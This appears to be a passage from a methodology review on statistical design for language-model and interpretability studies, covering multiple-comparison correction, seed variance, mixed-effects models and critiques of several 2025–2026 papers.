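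Comparing many methods also makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found that testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false difference 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about 4%. Among his six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

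*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) is a good example of how to account for variation between training runs. The researchers trained 72 language models, three seeds for each of 24 conditions, and gave every run its own random intercept. The same seed affects all of a trained model's answers, so testing thousands of items can't replace training with more seeds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, three seeds leave a standard error of about 0.017 in each cell, nearly as large as the 0.02 assumed in the invented example.

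*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, places each model within its family, as described above. It includes size as a fixed effect and has a random effect for each combination of model and language. The researchers measure how much facts about the languages explain by adding them to the analysis and checking how much this variation shrinks. An interpretability study could do the same with $G$, adding each model's width to see whether it accounts for a method's uneven performance.

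Such an analysis can't make up for having too few families. With three families, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between families runs from about half the estimate to six times it. A study of two or three families should treat them as fixed effects and limit its conclusions to those families.

The data also limit which interactions a study can include. *DEPART* (2026) covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It has random effects for every pair of these factors but not for all three together. With one score per combination, the three-way interaction is indistinguishable from noise. Random effects also pull poorly measured interactions towards zero, so a few odd scores are less likely to be mistaken for a real interaction.

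### Studies that come close

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) examines how two vision-language models represent whether a noun is singular or plural. The analysis predicts an odds score using separate terms for the interpretability method, the model, the type of cue and the number of distracting nouns, with a random effect for layer. Linear probes and difference in means both did worse than distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by intervening on the model. The choice of model had its own significant effect, and scores fell as the number of distracting nouns grew.

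This is the right kind of analysis, but it includes no interaction between method and model. It therefore assumes that each method's advantage is the same on both models, which a crossed design should test. Distracting nouns make the task harder, but their number doesn't measure how strongly the activations represent the feature.

Another intervention study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), does include an interaction with size, which tests whether the effect of linguistic distance between two languages changes as models grow. The analysis has random effects for the model and both languages. The researchers also tried to let effects vary between groups, but had to remove those terms to make the analysis converge. A study with only a few subject models is likely to have the same problem.

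*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) is the nearest example for feature strength. It steers models at several strengths and predicts the response from the strength, with a random intercept for each test item. Replacing the response with a detector's output would give the strength part of the full design.

van der Ben and colleagues come closest to measuring the whole pipeline, but they analysed each subject model separately, so their equation has no model effect. As published, it also has no residual term, which leaves noise and interactions without a place of their own. Even a residual term needs careful reading. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), which uses a similar equation, warns that when an analysis includes only main effects, the residual contains interactions as well as random variation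 between repeats.

No published study appears to cross method, model size and feature strength. Such a study would take a lot of compute but would be possible. Four methods, two families with three sizes each, and three seeds would require 72 trained detectors, fewer than the 90 SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained. Testing each detector at five or six strengths would require no further training.
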